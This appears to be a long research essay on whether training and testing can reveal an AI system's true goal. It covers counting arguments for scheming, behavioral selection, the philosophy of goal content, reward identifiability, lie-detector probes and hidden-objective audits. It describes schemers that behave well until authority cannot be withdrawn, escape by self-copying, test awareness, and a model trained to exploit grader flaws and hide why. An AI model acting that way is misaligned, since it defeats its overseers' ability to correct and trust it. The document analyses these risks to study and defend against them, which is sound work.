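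One commenter on the essay thinks this is the counting argument in different words. The specification "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that stops at "the goal is" and leaves the rest to whatever random bits come next in memory. The shorter specification covers an enormous number of goals, and calling it simple is another way of saying that.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description", then how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it, and a language is efficient when it gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. Calling schemers simple in an efficient language just means calling them likely, so their simplicity can't be a reason to think they are likely.

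They offer a second parody, which is less convincing than the first. An overfitting network can do something very simple outside its training data, such as always answering 0, while a network that generalizes has to do something complicated there. By this reasoning, overfitting should be simpler, and training should prefer it. But the overfitting network still needs those 18,000 bits to know when to start answering 0. A schemer doesn't need a list of its training situations, because it can recognize them the way a person recognizes an exam, from general knowledge that a capable model needs anyway.

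On the biases of real networks, Belrose and Pope think the evidence points against scheming:

- Deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would find it hard to carry out the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need.
- Networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it is safe to do so.

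They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Neither point seems strong enough to support a number that low. Anthropic's sleeper agents changed their behavior dramatically when the year in the prompt changed, although researchers had trained them to do so. Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they act, so the depth of the network limits them less.

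Defenders of the counting argument accept that deception is a demanding skill that untrained networks lack, as early language models did. They reply that the worry is about systems that already plan well, and that by then training has overcome whatever made planning improbable at the start. They also grant that any pressure to use less computation counts against a schemer, because it has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, but they think the effect may be tiny.

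### What training selects for

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict an AI's motives by asking what causes them, rather than by counting the possible ones. A network contains many computations that influence its actions, and training with rewards strengthens the ones that led to rewarded actions. So we should expect motives that strengthen themselves through the behavior they cause.

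Take a model in training to write code. Its actions determine how many test cases its code passes and how highly an automatic grader rates it. Those two results determine its reward, the reward determines which motives still have influence when people use the model, and that influence has consequences in the world. Mallen and Shlegeris identify three types of motive that would do as well as possible in this process:

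- A **fitness-seeker** wants reward, or something else very close to being selected, such as influence in deployment for its own sake.
- A schemer wants some distant consequence of being selected. It might want paperclips, and therefore power, and therefore influence in deployment.
- A **kludge** is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, which add up to the highest possible reward.

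Schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges could act very differently later. A schemer would probably try to gain long-term power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers seem more controllable, since they are fairly likely to keep responding to whatever is rewarded at the moment. Depending on their ingredients, some kludges would carry on much as in training, and some would take over the world if they had the opportunity.

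The intended goal does slightly worse than all three whenever the reward has flaws. If a test case contains a mistake, a model whose only goal is to write correct code will fail it, while models with the other three goals will give the wrong answer that passes. The training record then counts against the intended goal, as it did with the mistaken rater.

The disadvantage may not be decisive, because real training stops well short of the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain ways to cheat, so the algorithm never rewards those ways. Developers can also change the training instructions to match what they actually reward. If they tell the model to pass the tests even where the tests are wrong, doing so counts as following instructions.

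### The implicit prior

Since several motives can earn top marks, something other than reward has to decide between them. Mallen and Shlegeris call it an implicit prior and compare the whole process to Bayes' rule, with selection in the role of the evidence. They list these factors:

| Factor | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Imitation learned in pretraining | Behavior close to that of the pretrained model, though less so after more training with rewards |
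| Simplicity | Fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motive may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
| Counting | Schemers over fitness-seekers, since many different long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Speed | Fitness-seekers over schemers, which have an extra step of reasoning to do, and kludges over both |
| Disuse | Reward-seekers over schemers, whose other motives may waste away if training never calls on them |
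| Prominence | The intended goal, if a model spec and human writing make it very familiar to the model |

Nobody has measured how much weight each factor deserves. The counting argument is now one of six factors, and it applies only to the comparison between schemers and fitness-seekers. Developers can influence prominence more easily than the other factors, though the mixed results of midtraining suggest that they can't do so reliably. Mallen and Shlegeris also warn that their model would be of little use if motives depend heavily on the order of events in training. For example, an AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have worked.

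They add that a schemer might see better ways to serve its goal than getting selected, such as copying itself out of the developers' control or bargaining with them, and that it could lose influence by trying them. It also has to tell a real opportunity from a trap. If it is as bad at this as Mythos 5 was at telling real people from simulated ones, it will sometimes reveal itself, and developers can then retrain it or decline to release it.

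Developers also test models after training, which changes what gets selected. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A schemer refuses because accepting would put its deployment at risk, and a model with the intended goal refuses because the action is harmful. Developers who discard every model that accepts remove the reward-seekers but still can't tell schemers from models with the intended goal.

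## Whether there is a definite goal to find

A developer who asks whether a model is a schemer, a reward-seeker or a system with the intended goal usually assumes that exactly one of these descriptions is true. Calling goals "rivals" also suggests that, of the several goals that fit the behavior, one really is the system's. Philosophers have long debated this assumption, using a frog as their standard example.

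### Flies and black dots

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. In a pond where nearly all such things are flies, this keeps a frog fed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, asked what the frog is aiming at. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots would snap at the same things and leave the same number of descendants, so natural selection could not have favored one over the other.

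Fodor called this the **disjunction problem**. It arises for a simple theory of meaning, on which an animal's brain state stands for whatever causes it. If flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, the theory implies that the state means "fly or pellet" (a disjunction joins alternatives with "or"). The frog then makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet, and no animal could mistake one thing for another.

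CoinRun's training levels were like the frog's pond, because the reward could not favor a network that aimed at the coin over one that aimed at the wall. Moving the coin separates the two, just as a biologist can flick pellets at a frog, but it doesn't fully determine the network's goal. If a network runs past the coin, its goal may be to go right, or its goal may be the coin and it may have a fixed, false belief that coins are always at the right-hand end, and both descriptions fit every move it makes.

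According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the usual reply to Fodor is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting dark specks and swallowing food both helped it survive. The philosopher Karen Neander adds that a frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and evolution can't have selected it for a sensitivity it never had. On her view, the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog makes no mistake about a pellet. On other theories, it represents food, or small, dark, moving food.

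Some philosophers conclude that there is no single right answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that, if so, many states in the human brain would probably lack definite contents too, which is hard to reconcile with cognitive science.

### Causes or summaries

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope distinguish two views of goals. Goal realism holds that a goal is something inside the system that explains its behavior. Goal reductionism holds that describing a goal only summarizes patterns of behavior. A trained network has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and people may find it convenient to sum them up as the pursuit of a goal.

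They defend reductionism, drawing on the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Alex Rosenberg. Dennett held that we may treat anything as having beliefs and goals if doing so predicts what it does. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Rosenberg went further and denied that goals with precise contents can exist in the physical world, so on his view Fodor was looking for a fact that doesn't exist.

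Everyday beliefs often have indefinite contents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes someone who gets to the office without a keycard and says it is at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, but the belief is real enough for us to predict where they will look tonight.

The best argument for reductionism is that a goal can't change unless behavior changes in at least one possible situation. If two systems would act alike in every possible situation, a difference in their "real" goals would have no practical consequences. Belrose and Pope add that an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital program that prompts a language model for many surgical plans, scores each with a network trained to predict malpractice lawsuits,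 and picks the plan with the lowest score. Given enough plans, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, so "avoid lawsuits" is a poor description of the program. A realist can answer that the program's goal is a low score, and that knowing this would have made the cleaning plan less surprising.

The best argument for realism is that an internal state, such as the nephew's desire for his aunt's house, can explain a change that no summary of past behavior would predict. Behavior also depends on both goals and abilities, so a system that never reaches the exit may lack the ability to find it rather than the goal of reaching it.

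Researchers can look for such states. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map and the plans.

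Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such methods can measure goals objectively. One objection is that different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a probe given only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This result doesn't carry over to the maze study, where the probes read one model's activity while it worked. Their other objection is harder to answer. A mouse may search for cheese while representing only "something yellow", in which case part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside its head.

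Belrose and Pope also argue that realism leads to absurdity, because it led Fodor to reject natural selection. This inference is hasty, because Neander's theory gives the frog's perception a definite content without rejecting natural selection. The evidence so far suggests that some systems have internal states that deserve to be called goals, but not that every such state has a content precise enough to distinguish "coin" from "yellow thing".

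### The riddle without goals

Suppose reductionism is correct. Let *π* be a system's policy and *T* the set of training situations. Developers have seen what *π* does in *T*. But for any situation *s* outside *T*, many policies agree with *π* throughout *T* and differ from it in *s*, so these observations don't determine which policy the system follows.

The question of what the network will do in *s* is the same riddle, stated without mentioning goals. It has a definite answer, because the network's settings determine what it does in *s* whether or not anyone can identify its goals. Goodman likewise asked about the color of the next emerald, not its inner nature.

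Reductionists define a system's goal by its behavior, including what it would do in every possible situation. Developers have seen only a small part of that behavior, so reductionists still face the question of how the system will act in the situations developers haven't seen. Belrose and Pope say that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. But a system in use is likely to encounter some that training left out, and Belrose and Pope list its behavior there among the "major open questions". If they are right, counting possible goals makes little sense and developers can stop looking for a hidden goal with a precise content, but developers still have to predict what the system will do.

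A realist who knew the system's goal for certain might not be able to predict it either. Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI has a known goal, chooses the best action by its own lights, and has learned exactly what each action leads to in training. In their example, it picks one of two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good outcome, and blood pressure also matters. In training, the first treatment succeeds in 40% of patients and the second in 60%. The AI then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of how the disease works fit all the training data:

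| | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the other drug, on model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the other drug, on model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned model A will choose the second treatment for the new patients, and one that has learned model B will choose the first. Nobody can tell from an AI's past choices which model it has learned, but the data do narrow the possibilities. Before any observations, the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage with the new drug could be anything from −1 to 1. Afterwards, it must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range excludes zero, so observers can be sure which option the AI will avoid. This happens more easily when the new condition was common in training.

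### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior leaves goals open even for an observer who knows everything a system would ever do. They were thinking of an AI that tries to learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It has three parts:

- A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1.
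- A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes.
- A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Their first theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into *π*. The proof is one line, because a planner can follow *π* whatever the reward. So behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function or determine how rational the agent is.

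In this example, a CoinRun character at a fork always goes right, toward the wall, even though the coin is on the left. The first three rows below are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and the last row is the mistaken coin-seeker.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | If someone made the planner fully rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Goes right |
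| Fully anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Goes left |
| Fixed policy: goes right regardless | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Rational, but believes the coin is on the right | 1 | 0 | Goes left |

These pairs lead to the same action in every situation, so they are not rival goals in the earlier sense. No test of the character as it is can tell them apart, and predicting what it will do doesn't require it. The last column shows where the difference matters. When developers improve a system's planning to build a more capable version, what the new version does may depend on whether the old one was pursuing one goal well or a different goal badly.

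The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent get what it wants. If an assistant knows nothing about the right reward function, whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

An obvious remedy is to choose the simplest compatible pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails:

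1. Any compatible pair yields the policy when someone applies the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. The degenerate pairs are easy to build from the policy. One adds "ignore the reward", and another adds "give 1 for whatever the policy does, and take the highest reward". All of them are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Any pair (*p*, *R*) has a mirror image, in which the reward is −*R* and the planner flips the sign before it plans. The mirror image produces the same policy and is only slightly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes what someone wants from its exact opposite.
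4. The true pair is probably well above the minimum, because it has to describe human irrationality in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine.

Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, each degenerate pair takes 1,010, and the true pair takes 1,200. A simplicity prior then makes each degenerate pair 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable as the true one.

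The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, but the fourth is a conjecture. Human behavior is extremely complicated, and people may behave as they do *because* they have certain desires and plan in certain flawed ways. The shortest program for the policy might then compute the true pair, which would take about 1,000 bits, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann reply, in effect, that judgments about what counts as a bias differ between cultures, and even within one person from day to day, so they must contain information that the policy lacks. This is plausible but not a proof.

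The mirror image remains a problem even if the conjecture is false. For some purposes the difference is only notation. An engineer can describe a thermostat as maximizing comfort or as minimizing discomfort, and the room gets equally warm. But if someone takes the number that the thermostat minimizes and gives it to a machine that maximizes, the machine will maximize discomfort.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

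Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They conclude that learning what someone wants requires **normative assumptions** about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when a friend is acting irrationally.

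Experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is perfectly rational, sees its whole environment and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design new environments for it. Perfect rationality is the strongest of these assumptions, and Arghal and colleagues think the conditions are unlikely to hold for language models. In their mazes, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. The model may have had a weak goal of getting the key, or it may have been wrong about what the key was for.

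A weaker assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, so that it chooses better actions more often but not always. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what this leaves open in a single environment, however much data there is. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is a reward that fits, so is

*r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − *β* E[Φ(*s*′)],

where Φ is any bounded function of the situation, *s*′ is the next situation, E is the expected value and *β* is the weight the agent gives to the next step. The extra terms pay the agent for being in one situation and charge it for moving to the next. Along any path they cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the start, so no action gains on another.

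One member of this family is the logarithm of how often the agent takes each action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this "reward" always fits perfectly, much like the fully rational degenerate pair. It also explains that rewards that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behavior in another, because the extra terms may no longer cancel when the actions' consequences change. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits, so observers can rely on them without knowing which reward is right.

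If the assumption about rationality is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a real agent can depart from each of the most common models of how agents choose before the inferred reward is faulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids choosing such a model by hand. It trains a program to infer rewards from behavior, using agents whose rewards are already known. This replaces an assumption about rationality with an induction from those agents to a new one, so somebody has to judge whether the new agent is similar to them in the respects that matter.

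Developers can also examine the inside of a trained network, which gives them evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't cover. In CoinRun, the critic's reward estimates did not depend on the coin, which is evidence against the idea that the network's goal was the coin and it was mistaken about where the coin was. But the critic and the actor also generalized differently about the wall, so anyone naming the network's goal has to decide which part counts, although only the actor determines where the character goes.

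## Whether an inductive bias can be positive evidence

When developers say that training favors the intended goal, they may only mean that they give that goal a high prior because they find it simple or natural. They may instead be reporting experiments in which a learning algorithm could have produced different goals but, over many trials, usually produced the intended one. Or they may have looked inside a finished system and found something that a system with a rival goal would probably lack. The experiments and the inspection can be evidence about the system, but a preference for simple goals isn't.

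### A preference and a track record

Suppose Ann and Ben each give odds of 4.5 to 1 that a new model has the intended goal rather than a natural proxy. Ann gives these odds because she prefers simple hypotheses and the intended goal seems simpler to her. Ben trained twenty similar models on ambiguous examples, tested them on cases that separate the two goals, and found that seventeen had learned the intended goal.

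Ann would give the same odds if every network ever trained had learned a proxy. Her preference isn't an observation, so it has no likelihood ratio, and she can't give a colleague who finds the proxy simpler any reason to agree with her. That doesn't make her irrational, since everyone has to start from some prior. But Ben's odds depend on what his models learned. If only three of the twenty had learned the intended goal, he would give odds of 4.5 to 1 against it.

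Ben's result is evidence about what his algorithm does, and it becomes his prior for the next model. When that model makes no mistakes in training, his odds stay at 4.5 to 1, because by Bayes' rule a perfect record can't change them if both goals would produce it. So a measured bias can be positive evidence for the intended goal, but the evidence comes from other systems and is weaker the less they resemble the new one.

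Ben's odds come from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case is a success is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For 17 successes in 20 cases this gives 18/22, or about 0.82. The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance *p* of success, independently of the others, and that before the first case every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 17 successes and 3 failures, the probability of each value is proportional to *p*¹⁷(1 − *p*)³, and the average of *p* is 18/22. The value of *p* is still quite uncertain after 20 cases, since the middle 95% of the probability covers values from 0.64 to 0.95.

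Starting with every value of *p* equally likely is also a choice of prior, but it matters less as cases accumulate. A pessimist who starts as if ten extra models had already failed would put the probability at 0.56 after Ben's twenty cases. If the next 180 models succeed at the same rate, making 170 successes out of 200, the pessimist reaches 0.81 and Ben 0.85. Two people who disagree about a pair of rival goals do not converge in this way if they see only training behavior, however much they see.

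Nobody has a record like Ben's for a modern AI system. An estimate from the published cases would be much lower. In CoinRun, the cheese maze, the game with keys and chests, and the world of colored spheres, the network followed something other than the intended goal, and Laplace's rule turns 0 successes out of 4 into a probability of one sixth. But researchers designed three of those four environments to produce the failure, so the sample is biased toward failure and is a poor guide to training in general. Counting commercial products would bias the result the other way, because companies try not to release models that fail their tests.

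### Which cases are comparable

Even with a fair sample, Ben has to assume that the next model is another case of the same kind. Suppose all twenty of his models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the next one has 100 billion. Call a training run "F" if the model has fewer than 10 billion parameters and learns the intended goal, or has at least 10 billion and learns the proxy. Seventeen of Ben's twenty runs are F. By Laplace's rule, the next run has a 0.82 probability of being F, which for a model with 100 billion parameters means learning the proxy. But the same rule, applied to the same twenty runs, also gives a 0.82 probability that the next model learns the intended goal.

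This is Goodman's riddle again, with models in place of emeralds. Ben can fairly object that nobody has suggested a reason for the bias to reverse at 10 billion parameters. He can't dismiss the importance of size so easily, though, if his results look like this:

| Parameters | Models that learned the intended goal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4 of 4 |
| 1 billion | 4 of 4 |
| 2 billion | 4 of 4 |
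| 4 billion | 3 of 4 |
| 8 billion | 2 of 4 |

The total is still 17 of 20. But if only the 8-billion-parameter models are similar enough to the next one, the probability of the intended goal is 3/6, or 0.5, and lower if the decline continues. The decline may be due to chance. If size made no difference, all three failures would still be among the eight largest models about one time in twenty, and Ben noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. Laplace's rule doesn't specify which similarities between models matter, so Ben has to decide that himself.

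We have ordinary reasons to expect some biases to change. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that habits from pretraining will matter less as developers train models harder on rewards, so a preference that Ben measured after light fine-tuning might not survive heavier training. Test awareness is a different problem, because a schemer that recognized Ben's test cases would pass them. If his small models never suspected a test but the next model does, their record may not be representative of the next model, and its own test results may be misleading.

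### The regress and a local reply

Ben could measure how the bias changes with size and extend the curve to 100 billion parameters. But many curves pass through his points, and they diverge at larger sizes. He could check whether such curves were accurate for earlier generations of models, but that record also fits more than one prediction about the next generation. Each answer relies on another generalization that someone can question in the same way.

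Muhlstein argues this is unavoidable. Someone who assumes the truth belongs to a limited class of hypotheses usually has reasons, but those reasons came from earlier observations and are fallible. He also shows that after any finite set of observations, the range of possible opinions about what comes next is as wide as it was at the start. So no amount of research on biases would force a colleague who believes in F to agree with Ben.

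One reply is that science has never needed to stop this regress. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that debates about the no-free-lunch theorems share Hume's idea that inductive methods must rest on a general principle that the world is friendly to induction. They side with philosophers who doubt that such a principle makes sense and think that particular facts about a subject justify inductions about it.

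The philosopher John Norton gives a good example. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so we infer that all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, but we don't infer that all wax does. The two arguments have the same form, but the chemistry differs. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. Chemists established those facts by earlier inductions, which relied on other particular facts.

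On this view, Ben needs only a specific claim, not a proof that biases persist in general. He could claim, for instance, that models with the same architecture and training data resolve this ambiguity in the same way from 8 billion parameters to 100 billion, and test this at 16, 32 and 64 billion. Someone who believes F also has to predict what those models will do, and the first result may refute one side. F could be revised to put the change at 90 billion, but without a reason for that number, the revision deserves little attention.

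Muhlstein is skeptical about simplicity but reaches a similar position. In his view, learners inherit beliefs and revise them, so we can observe improvement but can never measure how well a learner will generalize without starting from some beliefs. He treats culture, science and even evolution as parts of one long process of this kind. He also points out that a learner that gives a hypothesis zero probability can never discover that it is true, and the local reply depends on avoiding this. Ben may reasonably bet that his bias will persist, but he should leave some probability on its changing, or he can't learn from the larger models that it has.

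This seems a good enough answer to the skeptic about ordinary research. The regress is real, but it also applies to melting points, and everyone accepts that chemists know something about bismuth.

### When failure is costly and comes once

The local approach works well in chemistry partly because mistakes do little harm. If a sample of bismuth melts at the wrong temperature, the chemist loses an afternoon and learns something. If developers give a system control over something vital and then find that it can prevent them from taking that control back, they learn that their assumption was false too late to use the lesson. Their earlier observations also come from situations in which they could still intervene, and this may be the most important difference between those situations and the new one.

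Suppose developers will accept at most one chance in 10,000 of such a failure. By Laplace's rule, after *n* successes in a row the probability that the next case is a failure is 1/(*n* + 2), so they need 9,998 straight successes. A large company could perhaps run that many tests. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the real situation is not comparable to the tests, and that the system fails half the time if it isn't. The risk is then at least 0.5%, fifty times the limit, however many tests the system passes. To get below the limit, the developers would have to be more than 99.98% sure that the tests are comparable, and that confidence has to come from what they know about scale, awareness and the like.

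*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of losing control over AI as at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game them.

So the local reply is not enough for an irreversible decision, though it is enough for many smaller ones, such as using a model to write code that a person will check. Developers can also break a large decision into smaller ones by giving a system slightly more authority at each stage and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. This is a good way to catch natural proxies, which tend to become apparent as situations become less familiar. It works much worse against a schemer, which would behave well for as long as developers could still withdraw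 its authority, so the argument in that case has to rely on something other than behavior.

### Looking inside

Two hypotheses about a network's goal can predict the same behavior in training but different internal activity. The likelihood ratio for an observation of the network's internals may therefore differ from 1 even when the ratio for its training behavior is 1. A gemologist has no similar evidence about grue, because nothing inside a green emerald indicates what color the next one will be.

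*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry 2026) describes a real example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers put the model in 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misaligned actions. It took no misaligned actions, and in over 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. They then looked for directions in the model's internal activity that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario". When they pushed the activity away from these directions, the model voiced less suspicion, and with some of the directions it took misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Random directions had neither effect.

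The behavioral test had given a rate of zero, so the intervention revealed something the test did not, but it didn't reveal a schemer. The altered model's rate was about 11%, no worse than its predecessor's, and Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

Finding a problem is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings) at Google DeepMind and thinks the methods may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool raises an alarm for 30% of models with a rival goal and 1% of models with the intended one. Ben starts with a probability of 0.82 for the intended goal. An alarm multiplies the odds of a rival by 30, and his probability drops to 0.13. If the tool raises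 no alarm, his probability rises only to 0.86, because it also misses 70% of models with a rival goal.

The figures of 30% and 1% would have to come from models whose goals researchers already knew, usually because they had trained the models to have those goals. Applying the figures to a new model again assumes that it is comparable to those models. Evidence from a model's internals is still subject to Goodman's riddle, but it can distinguish between goals that a behavioral test supports equally.

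### A reporter for the diamond

A natural way to use a system's internals is to train part of it to answer questions about what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the vault's camera will show under a possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The predictor must represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, so the information is somewhere inside it.

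The developers add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. At least two reporters would get a perfect score:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports where it is.
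- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and reports that.

The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, and disagree when no one can detect the tampering. They are much like honesty and its natural proxy, "say what the rater believes". Here too, mistakes in the training labels favor the proxy.

One proposed remedy rewards a reporter when its answers depend on the predictor's internal state. The human simulator uses only the video and the plan, so it would score badly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers then vary with the internal state without indicating whether the diamond is there. If simulating a human is much simpler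 and faster than translating, this strategy is too.

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they count a method as failed if they can describe one plausible situation in which it goes wrong. They say it isn't obvious whether real training would produce the simulator or a different reporter. A track record like Ben's would help here too, at least for reporters whose answers developers can check later.

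### Probes that track something else

Human labels cause part of the trouble, so other researchers tried to find a model's knowledge without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that relies on consistency. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", and let *x*⁺ be the question with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ the question with the answer "no". A probe reads the model's internal activity on each and returns a probability *p* that the answer is true. If the probe has found the model's knowledge, the two probabilities should add up to 1, and it should usually be confident. Burns and colleagues therefore trained the probe to minimize, over all questions, the sum of

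[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, and the second penalizes hedging. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that these terms don't single out knowledge. Let *h* be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as having an even number of letters. Set *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. The first bracket is then *h* − *h*, which is zero, and the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h* is also zero. Every such property gets a perfect score, so which one the method finds depends on its inductive bias.

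Farquhar and colleagues asked a large model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes trained by Burns's method and two similar ones fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Two of the methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead, and Burns's did so perfectly on many of its runs, which differed only in their random starting points. In another test, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what some character believes, which is close to the difference between the translator and the simulator.

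Labeling the examples doesn't solve the problem. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes that seemed to detect truth did badly on simple statements containing "not". They argued that even if a model has beliefs, a probe may detect some other property that correlates with truth in the training examples.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identify three such properties. They took eight probes from earlier work and tested them on data in which truth conflicts with how likely the model is to give an answer, with what a character the model is playing believes, or with obedience to instructions. For example, a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but disobedient, and "[11]" is false but obedient. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will rate the false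 answer as the more honest one. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

Another test used models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Some earlier probes were trained on examples where dishonest answers always followed an instruction to be dishonest, so they could succeed by detecting the instruction. Many probes failed when the researchers used the same character's instructions for both true and false answers.

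The team also trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. This works the same way as putting the coin in a random place. Adding cases that separate truth from obedience teaches the probe to ignore obedience, but someone first has to think of the property that needs separating from truth.

### Finding a hidden objective

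Interpretability can succeed without a perfect detector of truth. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers had first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to conceal why. The model went on to exploit other flaws from the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned to do whatever the graders score highly.

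Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used behavioral tricks, searches through the data, and a method that breaks internal activity into recognizable features. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The audit shows that investigators can find a goal that a model's answers don't reveal. It doesn't show how much examining the internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. The audit also used a model in which somebody had planted a definite goal.

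*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a later tool made of two trained language models. One describes a target model's internal activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from that description. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without the model's training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

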